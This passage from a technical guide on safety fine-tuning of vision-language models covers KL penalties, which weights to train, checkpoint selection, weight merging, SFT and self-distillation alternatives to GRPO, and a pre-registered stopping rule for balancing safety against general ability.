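$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r/\beta}$$

If a refusal gets a reward of 1 and a harmful answer gets 0, training with a KL penalty of coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.04$ this factor is about 70 billion, so the penalty hardly restrains the rewarded shift toward refusal. It mostly restrains changes that don't raise the reward, such as a drift from full explanations to curt ones. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is only 7.4, so a model that refused 10% of harmful requests before training would refuse about 45% afterward. These numbers are only a rough guide because GRPO rescales rewards and usually applies the penalty token by token. A developer could start with a coefficient of 0.01 to 0.04 and raise it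 if general scores fall.

### Which weights to train

Freezing the vision encoder prevents training from impairing how it reads images, but training can still damage the language model, as the collapse of Rong and colleagues' VLGuard models showed. Freezing may also forgo some safety gains. Pragma-VL first trains its encoder to group images by risk, and in its ablations this first stage as a whole made the model safer.

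Low-rank updates, the small add-on matrices that Han also used, save memory and are easy to remove. They can also improve safety, as Deng and colleagues showed. But they don't always protect general ability. The model trained without ordinary conversations lost 11.6 points on MMStar, even though it was trained with only low-rank updates.

Restricting weight updates is an indirect way to protect general ability, since the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly in *RL's Razor*. In *Taming the Implicit*, penalizing changes to important weights slightly increased forgetting under SFT, from 10.54 to 12.33 points. That experiment tested neither a frozen encoder nor low-rank updates under GRPO, so developers should compare these options on their own model.

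### Stages, checkpoints and merging

COSMO-RL starts with general tasks and adds safety later, because Ding and colleagues feared that training on complex tasks would erase earlier safety training. *Taming the Implicit* gives some support for this concern, since forgetting jumped after the mathematics stage. *Retaining by Doing* provides evidence against this concern, because GRPO on new tasks barely changed its text models' average score on other tasks, including safety tests. The computer-use agent that Kang and colleagues trained is also evidence against it.

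A joint final stage seems the safer choice, because the model keeps training on both safety and general reasoning. It could slow safety training if ordinary prompts take up too many of the updates, although giving them a fifth of the weight did no harm in the experiment by Deng and colleagues. Separate stages make it easier to tell where a decline in performance began, though.

Checkpoint selection also needs both safety and general tests. Developers who select only for safety will tend to pick a late checkpoint, and selecting only for MathVista score tends to favor one that is barely safe. A better method is to discard every checkpoint that misses the safety target, then choose the one with the smallest drop on its worst general test. The final comparison should use questions that were not used for selection. If ten checkpoints are equally good and chance moves each score independently with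 a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.9 points better than it is, on average.

Merging means averaging the weights of the base model, $\theta_0$, and the safety-trained model, $\theta_S$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta_S - \theta_0)$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the merged model is the safety-trained model, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is the base model. The developer can try 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 without further training. Ideally, general ability recovers faster than harmful answers return as $\alpha$ decreases, but the forgetting studies don't establish that it will. Halving the weight change may not halve the loss of general ability or the gain in safety. Each merged model needs the full safety tests, including jailbreaks, because it might still refuse openly harmful requests but answer disguised ones.

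### Two alternatives to GRPO

*MSR-Align* keeps SFT but changes the examples. Each one describes the relevant parts of the image, cites a safety rule, and explains whether to answer. GPT-4o graded the examples, and only those with full marks went into the dataset. After training on them, three small VLMs gave safe answers to between 93% and 99% of the prompts in three safety tests, compared with 55% to 75% after training on SPA-VL or BeaverTails-V. MM-Vet scores were as follows:

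| Model | Before | MSR-Align | SPA-VL | BeaverTails-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL | 29.3 | 28.9 | 28.1 | 28.0 |
| InternVL2.5-1B-MPO | 32.1 | 30.0 | 19.5 | 27.4 |
| VLM-R1 | 38.6 | 36.1 | 35.8 | 28.0 |

The paper overstates its results when it claims to preserve or even enhance reasoning, because all three totals fell. With 218 questions, each fall is small enough to be noise, and MSR-Align did less damage than either of the other datasets. The BeaverTails-V results for VLM-R1 and R1-VL are identical in every category, which is probably a copying error. The paper does not include a comparison with GRPO.

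A developer can also make SFT more like reinforcement learning by training on the model's own answers. Chen and colleagues had text models write new answers at the start of each pass over the data and fine-tuned them on the correct ones. This matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Fine-tuning only on answers the model had written before training did not prevent forgetting, so the answers have to be fairly recent.

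Intent-Privilege OPSD (on-policy self-distillation), the method that Deng and colleagues propose, also starts from the model's own answers but does without a reward:

1. The model writes one answer to an image and a request.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same image and request, together with a note on what the evidence shows and what remains uncertain. It then gives its own probabilities for each next token in that answer.
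3. The update moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, token by token.

The finished model works without the notes. The frozen copy is the base model with extra information, so its probabilities should usually be close to the base model's. *RL's Razor* suggests that a good target would have this property.

Deng and colleagues compared the result with other ways of training Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. MME-RealWorld tests how well a model reads detailed real-world images. The last column is the plain average over their five groups of safety tests.

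| Training | MMStar | MME-RealWorld | General aggregate | Safe and helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.0 | 32.0 | 53.3 | 34.7 |
| Intent-Privilege OPSD | 62.3 | 39.0 | 54.5 | 42.5 |
| SafeGRPO | 62.3 | 34.1 | 52.9 | 35.1 |
| SPA-VL | 59.7 | 30.8 | 50.0 | 39.7 |
| Think in Safety | 56.6 | 31.0 | 48.0 | 33.7 |
| VLGuard | 47.2 | 25.1 | 39.8 | 18.0 |

OPSD and SafeGRPO both roughly preserved general ability. OPSD's higher aggregate score comes entirely from MME-RealWorld, and Deng and colleagues sensibly claim preservation rather than improvement. On LLaVA, the aggregate fell from 33.9 to 33.6. OPSD took 8.05 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 40.88 for the GRPO-based method, which generates eight answers per prompt.

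The SafeGRPO row is valuable because it comes from a different team, Deng and colleagues. It again shows no large loss, but it doesn't show the average gain that Rong and colleagues reported. SafeGRPO also barely raised the share of safe and helpful answers in this test, and a method that changes a model's behavior so little would be expected to preserve most of its general ability. However, Deng and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, used a model that doesn't reason at length by default, and counted only answers with the top safety rating.

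The notes have to be accurate. When Deng and colleagues replaced the careful notes with existing annotations that contained guesses about bad motives, the share of safe and helpful answers on MOSSBench, which tests for over-refusal, fell from 37.0% to 12.6%, and the general aggregate score fell to 45.5.

### A stopping rule

A developer can combine these choices in a rule written down before training:

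1. Set a safety target, consisting of a maximum rate of harmful answers, with jailbreaks included, and a maximum rise in refusals of harmless requests. Apply the harm limit to the upper end of the confidence interval. No harmful answers to 300 prompts, for example, puts the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.
2. Set a margin for each ability.
3. Test checkpoints at regular intervals on a development set. Stop at the first one that meets the safety target without a clear loss. If the whole confidence interval for any ability lies below its margin, stop at once and change the training.
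4. Compare the chosen checkpoint with the base model on fresh questions. It passes if every interval lies above its margin. If an interval straddles the margin, the developer needs more questions before drawing a conclusion.

Smaller tests need wider margins. If 16% of answers change but the model has lost no ability, it has an 80% chance of passing with a margin of about 2 points on 3,000 POPE questions, 3 on MMStar, 3.5 on the usual subset of MathVista and 7.5 on MM-Vet. A developer who can't accept a 7.5-point loss in free-form answers needs a larger test than MM-Vet.

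When the model fails, the pattern of results suggests what to change first:

| Result | First change to try |
|---|---|
| Too many harmful answers, abilities intact | Train longer, with harmful prompts on which the model's answers still differ in safety |
| More refusals of harmless requests | Add harmless prompts that share the wording or image type of the refused ones; check the labels |
| Worse perception, but only when the model reasons first | Reward correct answers to visual questions and discourage needless length |
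| Worse mathematics, with shorter solutions | Add problems with checkable answers; stop rewarding brevity |
| Worse instruction following | Add instructions that a program can check |
| Losses with one prompt format only | Vary the format in training; restore or raise the KL penalty |
| Losses on most tests | Try an earlier checkpoint or a merged model, then a lower learning rate and more ordinary prompts |

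Each new attempt should start from the base model and change only one thing, or the developer won't know what helped. The developer should also limit the number of attempts, because a model will eventually pass by luck if it is tested on the same questions enough times. If no attempt passes, the developer can accept a larger loss of general ability and publish the size of that loss, or relax the safety target and add a separate filter for harmful requests.
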